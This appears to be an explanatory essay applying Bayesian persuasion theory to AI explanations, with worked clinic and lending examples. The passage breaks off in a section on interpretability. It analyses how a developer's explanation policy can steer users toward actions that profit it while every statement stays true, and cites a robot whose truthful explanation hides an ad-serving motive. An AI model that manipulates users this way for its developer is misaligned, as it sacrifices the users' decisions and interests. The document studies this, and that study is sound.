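# Bayesian persuasion and information design models of AI explanations

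## What it means to treat an AI explanation as persuasion

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influencing what people do by choosing what they learn. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) compares it with two more familiar ways to change someone's behaviour, changing her incentives and making an action easier for her. A persuader instead leaves her options and payoffs unchanged and controls the information. The theory assumes that she understands how he produces the information and reacts to it rationally. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the standard model, with the example of a prosecutor who chooses which forensic tests to order and must report all the results. Information design is the wider study of choosing who learns what while actions and payoffs stay fixed.

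The theory can be applied to artificial intelligence. Systems that recommend, score or diagnose often come with explanations, which *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) defines as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Someone chose the rule that produces the explanation, and may gain or lose by what the reader does next. Below, the developer is whoever chooses this rule (the "sender" of the economic models), and the user is the person who reads the explanation and decides (the "receiver").

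### Who chooses what an explanation shows

A program that looks for disease in chest radiographs may explain a prediction by highlighting features, colouring the patch of the image that counted most towards it. A lender's system may give a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, such as that the applicant would have got the loan with 3,000 dollars more in yearly income. A shopping assistant built on a language model may write out reasons, such as that a laptop is light and its battery lasts all day. Many highlights and counterfactuals are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output.

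In each case, someone had to choose what the explanation would include. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, point out that an explanation built from an item's features cannot mention all of them, because screens are small and long lists slow people down, so a rule has to select some. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats such a rule as a signaling scheme in the sense of Bayesian persuasion. When either a higher income or a smaller loan might have won a loan applicant approval, someone decides which counterfactual the applicant hears about. Written reasons leave the most room for choice. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment on persuasive wording, the researchers produced neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations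 by changing only the prompt, though the extreme version also picked up exaggerated and manipulative language. Some variation can occur without anyone intending it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists instability among the defects of current methods, since explanations can differ even for the same data and model.

### Beliefs and the explanation policy

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. The state is the relevant fact she does not know, here whether the patient has the disease. Her prior is the probability she assigns to disease before seeing the explanation, and her posterior is the probability she assigns afterwards. They score a biopsy that finds disease at 1, a biopsy that finds nothing at 0, and no biopsy at some value in between. If that value is 0.3, she should order the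 biopsy whenever her probability of disease is above 30%.

An explanation policy is the rule that fixes which explanation appears in which case, possibly with chance involved. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10% of patients have the disease, and that the software highlights a suspicious region in 90% of the scans of ill patients and in 20% of the scans of healthy ones. Bayes' rule gives her posterior when she sees a highlight:

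P(disease | highlight) = P(highlight | disease) × P(disease) / P(highlight) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

Among 1,000 patients, the software highlights the scans of 90 who are ill and 180 who are healthy, so her posterior after a highlight is one third. Of the other 730 patients, ten are ill, so her posterior without a highlight is about 1.4%. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each arises, is the prior of 10%. Bayes plausibility is the requirement that posteriors average to the prior in this way, and Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that it is the only limit Bayes' rule places on the beliefs a sender can bring about.

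That limit still leaves the developer room to influence how many biopsies the physician orders. For every thousand patients, she orders none without an explanation, because the 10% chance of illness is below her threshold. She orders 100 with a perfect explanation and 270 under the policy above. A developer that earns money on each biopsy would therefore prefer that policy to the perfect explanation. The developer could do better still, and the best policy can be calculated. Nobody has lied to the physician, and she has made no mistake in reasoning. The developer has pooled 180 healthy patients with 90 ill ones, meaning that it gives them the same explanation so that she cannot tell them apart. By her own scoring, the policy gives her 309 points per thousand patients, slightly more than the 300 she gets with no explanation but less than the 370 she would get with a perfect one.

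The highlight's meaning depends entirely on the developer's rule for showing it. If the developer loosened the rule so that half of all healthy scans got a highlight, the same highlight would indicate a one-in-six chance of disease. A physician who knew of the change would stop ordering biopsies, but one who didn't would still read the highlight as a one-in-three chance.

### What a user can learn from an explanation

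An explanation can give the user facts about the case that she has not seen, describe how the model works, or indicate how far to rely on it. Tintarev and Masthoff illustrate the first two with recommender systems. "It is a funny comedy" may help someone choose a film even when the system picked it using only other people's ratings. "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought" describes how the recommendation was made, not the item itself. As an example of the third, Phillips and colleagues imagine a bird classifier that reports finding a bird in a photograph too blurred for it to identify the species.

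Guo and colleagues prove that if an explanation is a fixed function of the case's features and the model's prediction, an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from it, because she could have worked out the explanation herself. The proof uses a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which shows that a signal computed from another signal can never be worth more than the original. A corollary is that if she has all the model's inputs, even the prediction adds nothing.

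The ideal reasoner in this proof knows exactly how every set of features relates to every state. The physician in the example learned from the highlight only because the calculation left out what she could see in the scan herself. Real users fall short of this ideal in ways that Guo and colleagues also model. One kind of imperfect reasoner works from a blurred version of the features, and another has the right beliefs but chooses her action with some error. An explanation can help the first kind if it takes less effort to use than the raw data.

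A meta-analysis that they cite found no significant gain in decision quality from adding explanations to AI assistance. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over judging without an explanation, while highlighting random words raised it by about 7. The two estimates overlap within their margins of error, so the choice of words to highlight may have contributed little to the gain.

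An explanation can therefore persuade only a user who lacks some of the facts, does not know the model, or cannot fully use the information she has. All three are usually true of an applicant whom a lender has turned down.

### Accuracy, good decisions and the developer's preferred action

People ask for explanations with at least three aims in mind, and an explanation can meet one without meeting the others. The first is to show accurately how the system reached its output. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from whether the output was right, since an explanation can accurately describe how a system arrived at a mistake. The second is to help the user make better decisions, and the third is to get the user to take a particular action. Tintarev and Masthoff include the last two among seven aims for recommender systems, defining effectiveness as "Help users make good decisions" and persuasiveness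 as "Convince users to try or buy". They warn that increasing persuasiveness may reduce effectiveness.

The third aim dates back at least to expert systems, the rule-based programs of an earlier generation. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) note that Buchanan and Shortliffe named acceptance and persuasion as goals of explanation for those systems. In interviews for *Questioning the AI* (2020), designers of AI products described product teams that worried about users trusting the system too little and wanted explanations to improve adoption. One designer said explanations could also convince users to invest in the system, for example by giving it access to personal information. Wanting adoption is not sinister, but a developer with this aim wants the explanation because of the action it prompts. Whether the user also benefits depends on how good the product is.

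Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, made a related distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations. Herman's persuasive explanations are fitted to how people think and what they prefer. This is broader than the sense used here, because it also covers what a teacher does. The distinction still matters for language models. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) observes that researchers often interpret free-text explanations as persuasive, aiming for plausibility, but mostly expect feature-based methods to describe the model.

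An explanation can be true in every sentence and still serve only the third aim. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) gives a small example in which a user helps a robot choose a route to a flag, and the robot recommends one that runs past advertisements. The robot explains that it is wide and can only move through wide spaces, that the gap between some boxes is narrow, and that the chosen route is among the shortest. All of this is correct, but the explanation leaves out that the designer put the boxes there and started the robot facing left so that it would pass the ads.

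Their remedy is to include the designer's goals in the explanation. They keep the usual explanation of the robot's behaviour and add a second part. This part shows that the best plans in this environment serve the designer's goal, and identifies something the designer could have arranged differently so that a best plan would not serve it. Since a designer may prefer to hide its influence, they expect the explainer to be an outside tool that the user runs, based on a guess about what the designer wants.

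They then tested it on 120 people in three equal groups, which got no explanation, the robot's explanation alone, or both the robot's and the designer's. Each ad took a few seconds of participants' time and didn't change their payment. The group that learned the designer's goal trusted the designer most and avoided the ads least. With two routes, they took the ad-free one 18.3% of the time, compared with 55.8% for people who got only the robot's explanation. With a third, impassable route added, the figures were 9.2% and 35%.

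Caglar and colleagues suspect that the ads were too minor a drawback to matter and that participants took the designer's goal as part of their instructions. One participant wrote that choosing otherwise "might be failing the brief". That reading is plausible, and it makes the study a poor test of how people treat a developer whose interests conflict with theirs. The result should still worry anyone who expects disclosure of motives to protect users by itself. The robot's partial explanation did not push people towards the ads, since the group that received only that explanation avoided them most. The example therefore shows how a true explanation can hide a motive, but not that hiding it steers people towards the ads.

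*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours the developer at the user's expense, for instance by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. On that view, pursuing the developer's goals is a fault only when the assistant puts them too far ahead of the user's interests.

### Three models of communication

Economists had models of self-interested communication long before Bayesian persuasion. The models differ in whether the sender can state falsehoods and whether the sender is bound in advance to a rule for what to send. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) uses these two differences to fit all three classic models into one game.

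| Model | Can the developer state falsehoods? | Is it bound in advance? | An AI explanation of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Yes | No | A shopping assistant writes whatever reasons it likes and nobody checks them |
| Verifiable disclosure | No, but it can leave facts out | No | A lender may give only true reasons, and picks which ones after seeing the case |
| Bayesian persuasion | Any message is allowed, but the user knows the rule | Yes | A vendor publishes its highlighting rule and cannot depart from it |

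In their game, the sender announces a rule for choosing messages based on the state, learns the state, and may then privately revise the rule. The message comes from the original rule with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0, the announcement doesn't bind the sender, and the game is cheap talk when messages can be false and disclosure when they can't. If it is 1, the game is Bayesian persuasion.

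The entry on falsehoods for Bayesian persuasion needs explaining. A binding rule could attach the label "suspicious" to healthy scans, as the invented software did to 180 of them. The user knows how often this happens, so she treats the label as evidence of a certain strength, whatever its literal wording. For this reason, Fréchette and colleagues find that under full commitment the theory predicts equally informative communication whether or not messages can be false. Commitment prevents the sender from distorting or concealing the result once it has come in. In *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, the economist Karthik Tadepalli asked whether the model could help people learn from a persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that it assumes an expert who must be truthful and chooses only which parts of the truth to reveal. He thought getting an AI to be truthful in the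 first place was the much bigger challenge.

Software applies the same rule to every case, but commitment also requires the audience to know that rule. In Kamenica's example of a school's grading policy, the school may know each student's ability before it sets the policy, as long as employers know how it assigns grades. Users of an AI product seldom know the corresponding rule, and the developer can change it with an update. Rules that involve chance are even harder to check, and *Explainable Information Design* (2025) doubts that a designer could credibly commit in practice to recommending a bad product exactly 43% of the time. Without commitment, how much persuasion is possible depends heavily on whether the user can verify what she reads.

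Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Proofs show what a self-interested developer would choose if certain assumptions hold, but not whether they do hold. Laboratory games, such as the one Fréchette and colleagues ran, show how people play when the experimenter has fixed the payoffs and knows the truth, although the messages in these games contain much less than a real explanation. Analyses of explanation methods can measure how many different explanations a provider could give for the same output, and so how much opportunity it has to persuade. Experiments with people who receive AI explanations, like the one on neutral and persuasive wording, can show whether presentation changes decisions and whether the decisions get worse. Studies of language models examine what the models do when a test gives them someone to persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*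 (2025) is one such study and uses Bayesian persuasion as its theoretical basis. Researchers mostly have to infer from this evidence what the developers of products already in use are doing.

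## Theory of the explanation policy that persuades best

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, a judge and a prosecutor both initially believe the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation always reveals the truth. The investigation that works best for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that he designed the investigation to win convictions.

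### The clinic example

The same numbers can be used in an example of an AI explanation. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients at a clinic need a certain treatment. The clinician treats whenever she thinks the probability of need is 50% or more, which is the right rule if an unneeded treatment and a missed one are equally bad. A developer supplies software that can identify who needs the treatment, and earns a fee each time she treats. The developer decides which patients' records will carry the explanation "clear signs".

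The developer's best policy shows "clear signs" for all 30 patients who need the treatment and for 30 of the 70 who don't, again three in seven. A clinician who knows this policy works out that half of the 60 flagged patients need treatment, which is just enough for her to treat them all. She doesn't treat the other 40, none of whom needs it.

| Explanation policy | Patients treated, per 100 | Correct decisions, per 100 |
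|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 70 |
| Best for the developer | 60 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 100 |

The explanation changes which mistakes she makes but not how many. Without it, she fails to treat 30 people who need treatment, and with it, she treats 30 people who don't. By her own scoring, she gains nothing from the software, although it could have made her right every time.

The developer can't flag any more healthy patients and still persuade the doctor. With one more, 30 of the 61 flagged patients would need treatment, and since that is under 50%, she would treat nobody. Dughmi and Xu (2016) make the same point in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* about a prosecutor who always claims "guilt". A judge who knew this would learn nothing from the claim and rely on her prior.

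The prior p and the clinician's threshold t, with p below t, limit the share q of patients she can be persuaded to treat. Her posterior for each treated patient is at least t, so these patients contribute at least q × t to her average posterior. That average must equal p, so q can be at most p/t, here 0.3/0.5 = 60%. The same formula applies to the biopsy example in the previous section, where 10% of patients were ill and the physician's threshold was 30%. The developer's best policy there leads to 333 biopsies per thousand patients, compared with 270 under the policy first described, and lowers the physician's score to 300 points, the same as with no explanation.

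### The general method

Trying out every possible policy would be hopeless. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this by working with the user's beliefs instead of with messages.

They begin with Bayes plausibility, the requirement that posteriors average to the prior. In the clinic the posteriors are 0.5 for 60% of patients and 0 for the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Since no other limit applies, anyone who picks posteriors that average to the prior can construct a policy that produces them, by this formula:

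P(message | state) = (posterior for that state after the message × frequency of the message) / prior for that state

This gives a "clear signs" probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for patients who need treatment and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for the rest. The developer can therefore choose the beliefs first and then derive the policy. The developer also never needs more messages than the user has actions, because merging messages that lead to the same action doesn't change her behaviour. In this model, "clear signs" has the same effect on the user as the word "treat", however much detail it contains.

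The next step is to write the developer's expected payoff as a function of the user's posterior. Picture a graph with the clinician's probability of need on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the developer's fee on the vertical axis, counted as 1 per treatment. The graph runs flat along the bottom until 0.5, jumps to 1, and stays there. (The jump comes at exactly 0.5 because the model assumes that a clinician who is indifferent does what the developer prefers. Without that assumption the developer would flag very slightly fewer healthy patients.)

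A policy with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph. A straight line joins them, and its height at the prior is the developer's average payoff. For full disclosure, the line runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.3. The line from the bottom left corner to the point where the graph jumps is steeper, and its height at the prior is 0.6.

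The concave closure of the payoff graph gives the height of the best of these lines at every possible prior. It is the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the graph, like a string pulled tight over the top. In the clinic example, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the probability goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the developer can get from any policy. The best policy produces the beliefs at which the curve touches the graph on either side of the prior. If the curve touches the graph at the prior itself, the developer can do no better than explaining nothing.

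The construction is older than the theory of persuasion. According to Kamenica, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that the country's negotiating strategy might reveal the nature of its arsenal. For half a century economists used it mainly to study repeated games.

Drawing the graph works only with two or three possible states. For more states, Dughmi and Xu compute the best policy with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, with one variable for each pair of a state and a recommended action. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of options, which can make the program too large to solve directly. They found an efficient exact method for options whose payoffs are independent and follow the same distribution. For independent options with different distributions,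 they proved that calculating even the developer's best expected payoff is #P-hard, so computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists. A real developer with many products to recommend may have to settle for a policy that is only close to the best.

### When to reveal everything, nothing or something in between

How much the developer should reveal depends on the shape of the payoff graph. If the graph is concave, curving like a hill, every line between two of its points lies on or below it. Splitting the user's belief into a higher and a lower one then gains the developer nothing, so no disclosure is best. If the graph is convex, curving like a bowl, the lines lie on or above it and full disclosure is best. If the graph is straight, every disclosure policy is equally good for the developer.

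These shapes can arise when, for example, the clinician sets the dose in proportion to how probable she thinks it is that the patient needs the drug. If the developer earns a flat rate per milligram, its graph is straight. If it earns less on each additional milligram, the graph is concave and the developer prefers her to know nothing, because a moderate dose for everyone pays better than large doses for some and none for others. If it earns more on each additional milligram, it prefers her to know everything.

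When the user chooses between treating and not treating, the developer's payoff is a step function of her belief. A step is neither concave nor convex as a whole, and this is the case where pooling helps the developer. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the developer can gain only if there is something it would like the user to know. It is sure to gain if, in addition, a small change in her belief would leave her action unchanged. Good news can then persuade her in some cases, while the bad news that has to balance it does the developer no harm, since she wasn't going to act anyway. When the user has a finite number of options, the second condition holds for almost every prior.

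The first condition fails if the user already does what the developer wants. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients needed the treatment. The clinician would treat everyone by default, so explanations could only lead her to treat fewer patients, and the developer would provide none. The same developer, charging the same fee, would therefore provide explanations to one clinic and withhold them from another, depending on the clinicians' prior beliefs.

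### Certain when she declines, barely convinced when she agrees

Under the clinic policy, and in far more general settings, a user who takes the action the developer likes least is certain that it is right, while a user who takes the favoured action is only just persuaded.

Both properties follow from asking how the developer could improve a policy that lacked them. If some of the untreated patients needed treatment, the developer could move them into the flagged group, which would make that group larger and "clear signs" more convincing. If 60% of flagged patients needed treatment, the clinician would have more evidence than she required, and the developer could flag more healthy patients and still persuade her. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the first property for any action that is the developer's worst in every state. Their general version of the second is that whenever the best policy leaves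 a user uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions, except in some cases that a slight change in payoffs would remove.

So a persuader can be candid about bad matches. In their example, a car salesman tells certain buyers frankly that a given car is not for them. His candour makes the remaining customers willing to pay more, ideally just enough that they buy. A shopping assistant's advice to some customers against a product is therefore weak evidence that it serves the other customers' interests.

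An outside observer could look for the same pattern in hospital records that showed which patients were given the "clear signs" explanation and which had needed treatment. Under the developer's best policy, half of the patients given that explanation and none of the others would have needed treatment. All the errors would be unneeded treatments, as many as the clinician was willing to accept. The observer would have to know the clinician's threshold and have follow-up data on untreated patients, which hospitals don't always collect.

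A well-meaning developer that wanted to avoid missing illness could produce similar evidence, though, because it would also flag doubtful cases and miss no sick patients. Comparing clinics would distinguish the two better. If clinicians somewhere were willing to treat at a 40% probability of illness, a developer maximising fees would flag 45 healthy patients there instead of 30, whereas a cautious one would have no reason to flag more than before.

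The most obvious audit, comparing a user's beliefs with outcomes, can't show how much the developer has held back. Kamenica notes that beliefs formed by Bayes' rule should be well calibrated, meaning that among all the cases to which a user gives a certain probability, that share turns out to be true. This holds for the clinician under the best policy just as it does under full disclosure. When she thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient needs treatment, half of those patients do. The audit can still identify a user who misunderstands the policy, because that user's beliefs may be poorly calibrated.

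The theory also predicts that, on average, an explanation never leaves a user who understands the policy worse off than no explanation would, because she can always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, the audience is probably not fully rational. Experiments in which people make worse decisions with an explanation than without one would be evidence against this model of the user.

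### What the user can still gain

The clinician gained nothing, but that may be specific to the example. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a user who judges a list of yes-or-no facts. She scores a point for every correct answer. An AI system that knows all the facts scores a point whenever she answers "yes", right or wrong. With one fact and a prior of 30%, this is the clinic example.

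The proof starts by adding the AI's score to the user's for each fact. If the fact is true, a "yes" earns each of them a point. If it is false, a "yes" earns a point only for the AI and a "no" only for the user, so the total is one either way. The expected combined score therefore cannot exceed the number of facts plus the expected number of true ones. In the clinic example, this limit is 130 points per 100 patients. Full disclosure reaches it with 100 correct decisions and 30 treatments, and the developer's best policy reaches it with 70 correct decisions and 60 treatments. Each treatment beyond the 30 needed means one fewer correct decision for the clinician.

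When the facts are statistically independent, the AI can apply the clinic policy to each one separately, and the user again gains nothing over her prior. When they are related, one message shifts several beliefs at once, and the AI may be unable to leave her exactly at the tipping point on all of them. She then learns some facts for certain. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six related facts in which she would get an average of 3.1 right from her prior alone and 3.9 with the AI's preferred policy.

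They also prove a limit on these gains. Among the policies that are best for the AI, even the best one for the user closes at most half the gap between the score she would have had anyway and a perfect score. Since she can expect to get at least half the answers right by following her prior, her score can rise to at most 1.5 times what it was. The six-fact example reaches about 1.26 times, so the true maximum lies between 1.26 and 1.5. These results depend on a special pair of goals, with an AI that only wants to hear "yes" and a user who values every fact equally. Within that setting, they show that the clinic example isn't an isolated case, and that a user gains from a self-interested explainer only to the extent that its subject matter is entangled.

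### Aligned, opposed and partly aligned interests

A developer paid for every correct decision would have a V-shaped payoff graph, highest at both ends, where the clinician is sure, and lowest at 0.5, where she is guessing. Because this graph is convex, the developer would disclose everything. A developer that profited from each of her mistakes would have the same graph upside down and would disclose nothing. The fee-earning developer's interests fall between these two cases, because it agrees with the clinician about the 30 patients who need treatment and disagrees about the other 70.

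In the clinic example, making the developer pay a penalty for each unneeded treatment doesn't improve the explanations unless the penalty exceeds the fee. If the penalty is smaller than the fee, every healthy patient in the flagged group still brings in money, so the best policy still flags 30 of them. Once the penalty exceeds the fee, the developer loses money on each of them and switches directly to full disclosure.

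Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar jump in an example about lobbying. A politician chooses a policy between 0 and 1 and wants it to be as close as possible to the social optimum. A lobby can fund a study to inform her. The lobby's ideal policy is a weighted average of the social optimum (weight α) and a fixed extreme position (weight 1 − α). Leaving out terms whose average no study can change, the lobby's payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's estimate of the social optimum. This is convex when α is above one half, so the lobby commissions a study that reveals everything, and concave when α is below one half, so it commissions no study. The choice depends on how much the lobby wants policy to respond to the facts (α). How extreme its fixed position is makes no difference, because that position affects only the omitted terms.

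They point out that this fits badly with the common observation that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry. They suggest that if such studies do benefit the funder, the audience may not be fully rational, the funder may be able to distort the results afterwards, or its payoffs may differ from those in the example.

Closer alignment can even make an explanation less informative. The clinician's preferences are defined as closer to the developer's if she becomes more willing to treat. This change always benefits the developer, who then needs less evidence to persuade her. The formula from the clinic example gives the best policy at each threshold.

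| Clinician treats at a probability of | Patients treated, per 100 | Of these, not in need |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 40% | 75 | 45 |
| 30% or less | 100 | 70 |

A clinician who insists on certainty gets full disclosure from a developer that cares only about its fees. A clinician willing to treat at 30% learns nothing, because the developer doesn't need to persuade her. In other cases, closer alignment makes the best policy more informative, as happens when α rises past one half in the lobbying example. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that the effect of alignment on informativeness is ambiguous in general.

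Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, set out to find exactly which changes in the sender's payoff lead to more informative policies. They consider cases where the payoff depends only on the receiver's average estimate of some quantity. If a change makes the payoff graph more convex, in a broad sense they define, the sender won't move to a strictly less informative policy. This doesn't guarantee a more informative policy, because two policies can each reveal something the other hides, in which case neither counts as more informative.

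Making a graph more convex guarantees a more informative policy for every prior only if the original graph has the crater property, which requires any valley in it to be steep-sided, wide and shallow. S-shaped graphs have this property, but many others don't. Making a graph less convex reliably reduces information only if the original was convex or concave throughout. These problems don't arise when there are only two possible states, so the clinic example is simpler than most real cases would be. A regulator who changed a developer's fees to encourage fuller explanations would often need to know users' prior beliefs to predict the result.

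Withholding information can also be meant to help the person being advised. Dughmi and Xu describe an investor who cares only about short-term returns and an adviser who cares about the investor's long-term returns. Each of two stocks is equally likely to be poor, moderate or high in the short term, with returns of 0, slightly over 1, and 2. In the long term, moderate stocks return 1 and the others return nothing. If the investor knew everything, he would pick a high stock whenever there was one, and his expected long-term return would be 1/3, the same as if he knew nothing. The adviser's best policy is to recommend the moderate stock when there is exactly one and otherwise to recommend a stock at random. Following this advice gives the investor a slightly higher expected short-term return than ignoring it, and raises his expected long-term return to 5/9. By his own short-term measure, however,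 he would do better with full information, which would give him about 1.44, while the advice gives him barely more than 1.

A user may also learn more when she has less freedom to act. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (2021) opens with a professor who calls two of his graduates great and says they are hard to compare. When he learns that the hiring committee can interview only one of them, he admits that one is a bit stronger. He wanted as many interviews for his students as possible, but with only one available, his interests largely matched the committee's.

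### Users who know something the developer does not

So far we have assumed that the developer knows exactly what it takes to persuade the user, but real clinicians differ in how cautious they are and in what they have noticed about the patient. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by having the developer calculate, for each belief it might produce, how likely a user is to act, averaged over everything she might privately know or want. The rest of the method is unchanged. Averaging tends to smooth out the steps in the graph, and the second property no longer has to hold, because some users end up more than barely convinced.

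Clinicians who are easy to persuade can benefit from having more cautious colleagues. Suppose, in a variation on the clinic example, that half of all clinicians treat when the chance that a patient needs treatment is at least 50%, the other half only when it is at least 80%, and the developer can't tell them apart. If it keeps flagging 60 patients in every 100, only the less cautious half will act, which gives 30 treatments on average. If it instead flags the 30 who need treatment and only 7.5 who don't, exactly 80% of flagged patients need treatment and everyone acts. The developer prefers this second policy because it gives 37.5 treatments. The cautious clinicians are barely convinced, as before, but the less cautious ones now make 92.5% of their decisions correctly instead of 70%. If only a fifth of clinicians were cautious, the developer would give up on persuading them and go back to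 flagging 60.

If the developer knew how cautious each clinician was, it would show each type its own explanation, and the less cautious ones would lose everything they had gained. Asking them wouldn't work, because every clinician would benefit from claiming to be cautious. Kamenica reports a similar general result from Anton Kolotilin and colleagues, who found that a sender gains nothing from being able to ask receivers about their private preferences. Data about a user's past behavior might still help the developer, because the user can't misreport it as easily.

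Users can also gather information themselves. A clinician whose belief is at her threshold would gain from even a slightly informative second test. Kamenica describes work by Ludmila Matyskova in which the receiver can pay for further information after seeing the message. The sender can always anticipate this and tell her enough that she has no reason to buy more. Her option to learn more never helps the sender, but it can leave her better or worse off.

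Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara studied a model in which sender and receiver start from different priors and the receiver's action depends only on her average estimate. They found that the sender almost always gains from providing some information, though not full information, even when the receiver's errors already suit him. Kamenica calls this result striking. It suggests that a developer may gain from explaining something to users who are already mistaken in its favour.

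### Policies simple enough to audit

The clinic policy requires the software to flag three in seven healthy patients, chosen by chance or by something irrelevant to their health. This rule would be hard to check and awkward to defend in public. In *Explainable Information Design*, Yiling Chen, Tao Lin, Wei Tang and Jamie Tucker-Foltz ask how much a designer loses when limited to simple rules. "Explainable" in the title means that an outsider should be able to understand and audit the policy itself.

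They give an example in which the best policy is odd even though it involves no chance. A school's students have averages spread evenly from 0 to 100. The better of two employers hires anyone whose expected average is at least 80, and the other hires anyone from 40 up. The school values a place at the first employer at 1 and at the second at 0.9. If it reveals nothing, every student has an expected average of 50, so the second employer hires them all and the school earns 0.9 per student. Its best policy, which no school would openly adopt, gives an A to students above 77.5 and also to those below 2.5, and a B to everyone between. The A students then average exactly 80 and the B students exactly 40, so the school earns 0.925 per student.

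The simple rules they allow instead cut the scale into consecutive intervals and attach one message to each, as ordinary grade boundaries do. They define the price of explainability as the designer's best payoff under such rules divided by its best payoff under any rules with the same number of messages. They prove that this ratio is never below 1/2 and that no better guarantee is possible in general. The proof uses the fact that some optimal policy divides the scale into intervals and needs at most two overlapping messages within each. A simple policy can keep the message that contributes more to the payoff and give it an interval of its own, where it appears at least as often as before. This preserves at least half the payoff.

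If the states are spread evenly over the scale, the guarantee improves to 2/3, provided the simple policy may use up to 50% more messages. The guarantee can't be higher, as a small example shows. Suppose the designer earns 1 only when the user's estimate is exactly 1/3 or exactly 2/3. With overlapping messages, the designer can always produce one of these estimates, but with intervals, only two thirds of the time.

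The loss can grow when the state has several dimensions, as when an explanation draws on many features of a patient. If each message has to cover a convex region (one without dents or gaps), the guaranteed share is 1/(m + 1) for m dimensions. If a stricter rule allows only boxes, such as "over 60 and with blood pressure above 140", the guaranteed share shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added, even when the states are evenly spread, and for some uneven priors the designer can lose everything. Finding the best interval policy is also NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, but Chen and colleagues give efficient ways to get close to it in many cases and to reach the guaranteed half. They leave open how to define the loss for a finite list of states, such as "needs treatment" and "does not".

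These bounds concern how much the designer loses by using a simple rule. They don't show that users gain, and sometimes the designer loses nothing. Earlier work established this for payoff graphs that are convex, concave or S-shaped, and the step in the clinic example counts as S-shaped. Suppose that patients' need for treatment is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the clinician treats a group when its average need is at least 0.7. With full disclosure, she would treat the 30% of patients above 0.7. The developer's best policy is to show "clear signs" for everyone above 0.4. The flagged patients then average exactly 0.7, and she treats 60% of all patients, the same share as in the original example. The rule is a single cut-off with no randomness, and any auditor could confirm that the software follows it.

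## Theory of how much of its reasoning an AI system should reveal

In the clinic example, "clear signs" had the same effect as "treat" because the clinician had no evidence of her own. Most professionals do have their own evidence, and it sometimes conflicts with the AI's recommendation. Their response then depends on why they think the AI reached a different conclusion, and the developer decides how much they learn about its reasons.

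### Attention and comprehension

In a recent economic model of AI persuasion, an AI and a user can disagree for two reasons. The AI may have noticed something the user missed (an attention difference), or the two may have the same evidence but disagree about which part of it matters (a comprehension difference).

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, and there are two places to look for a sign of disease, a scan and a blood test. For each patient, only one of them is critical, meaning it shows a sign exactly when the patient needs treatment. The other may show a sign by coincidence. The two are equally likely to be critical, and neither the doctor nor the AI can be sure which one is.

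Each of them has two skills. Attention (π) is the chance of noticing a sign that is there, and comprehension (p) is the chance of judging correctly which place is critical. The model assumes that they can miss signs but never see signs that aren't there. Fewer than half of patients need treatment (a share γ), and coincidental signs (a share λ) are no more common than that. A further condition requires both to be reasonably skilled:

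(1/γ + 1/λ − 2) × p + π > 1/λ

It ensures that someone who sees a sign only in the place she thinks irrelevant decides against treatment. The doctor and the AI therefore each favour treatment if and only if they see a sign in the place they consider critical. Finally, the doctor knows all these numbers, updates by Bayes' rule and wants to make the right decision.

An interpretable AI shows her which signs it found and which place it considers critical, while an uninterpretable one shows only its recommendation. Suppose she is against treatment and an interpretable AI recommends it. If the AI found a sign in the place she considers critical, she always changes her mind, because she had missed that sign. If it relies on the other place, she changes her mind only if her own comprehension is below a threshold that rises with the AI's comprehension.

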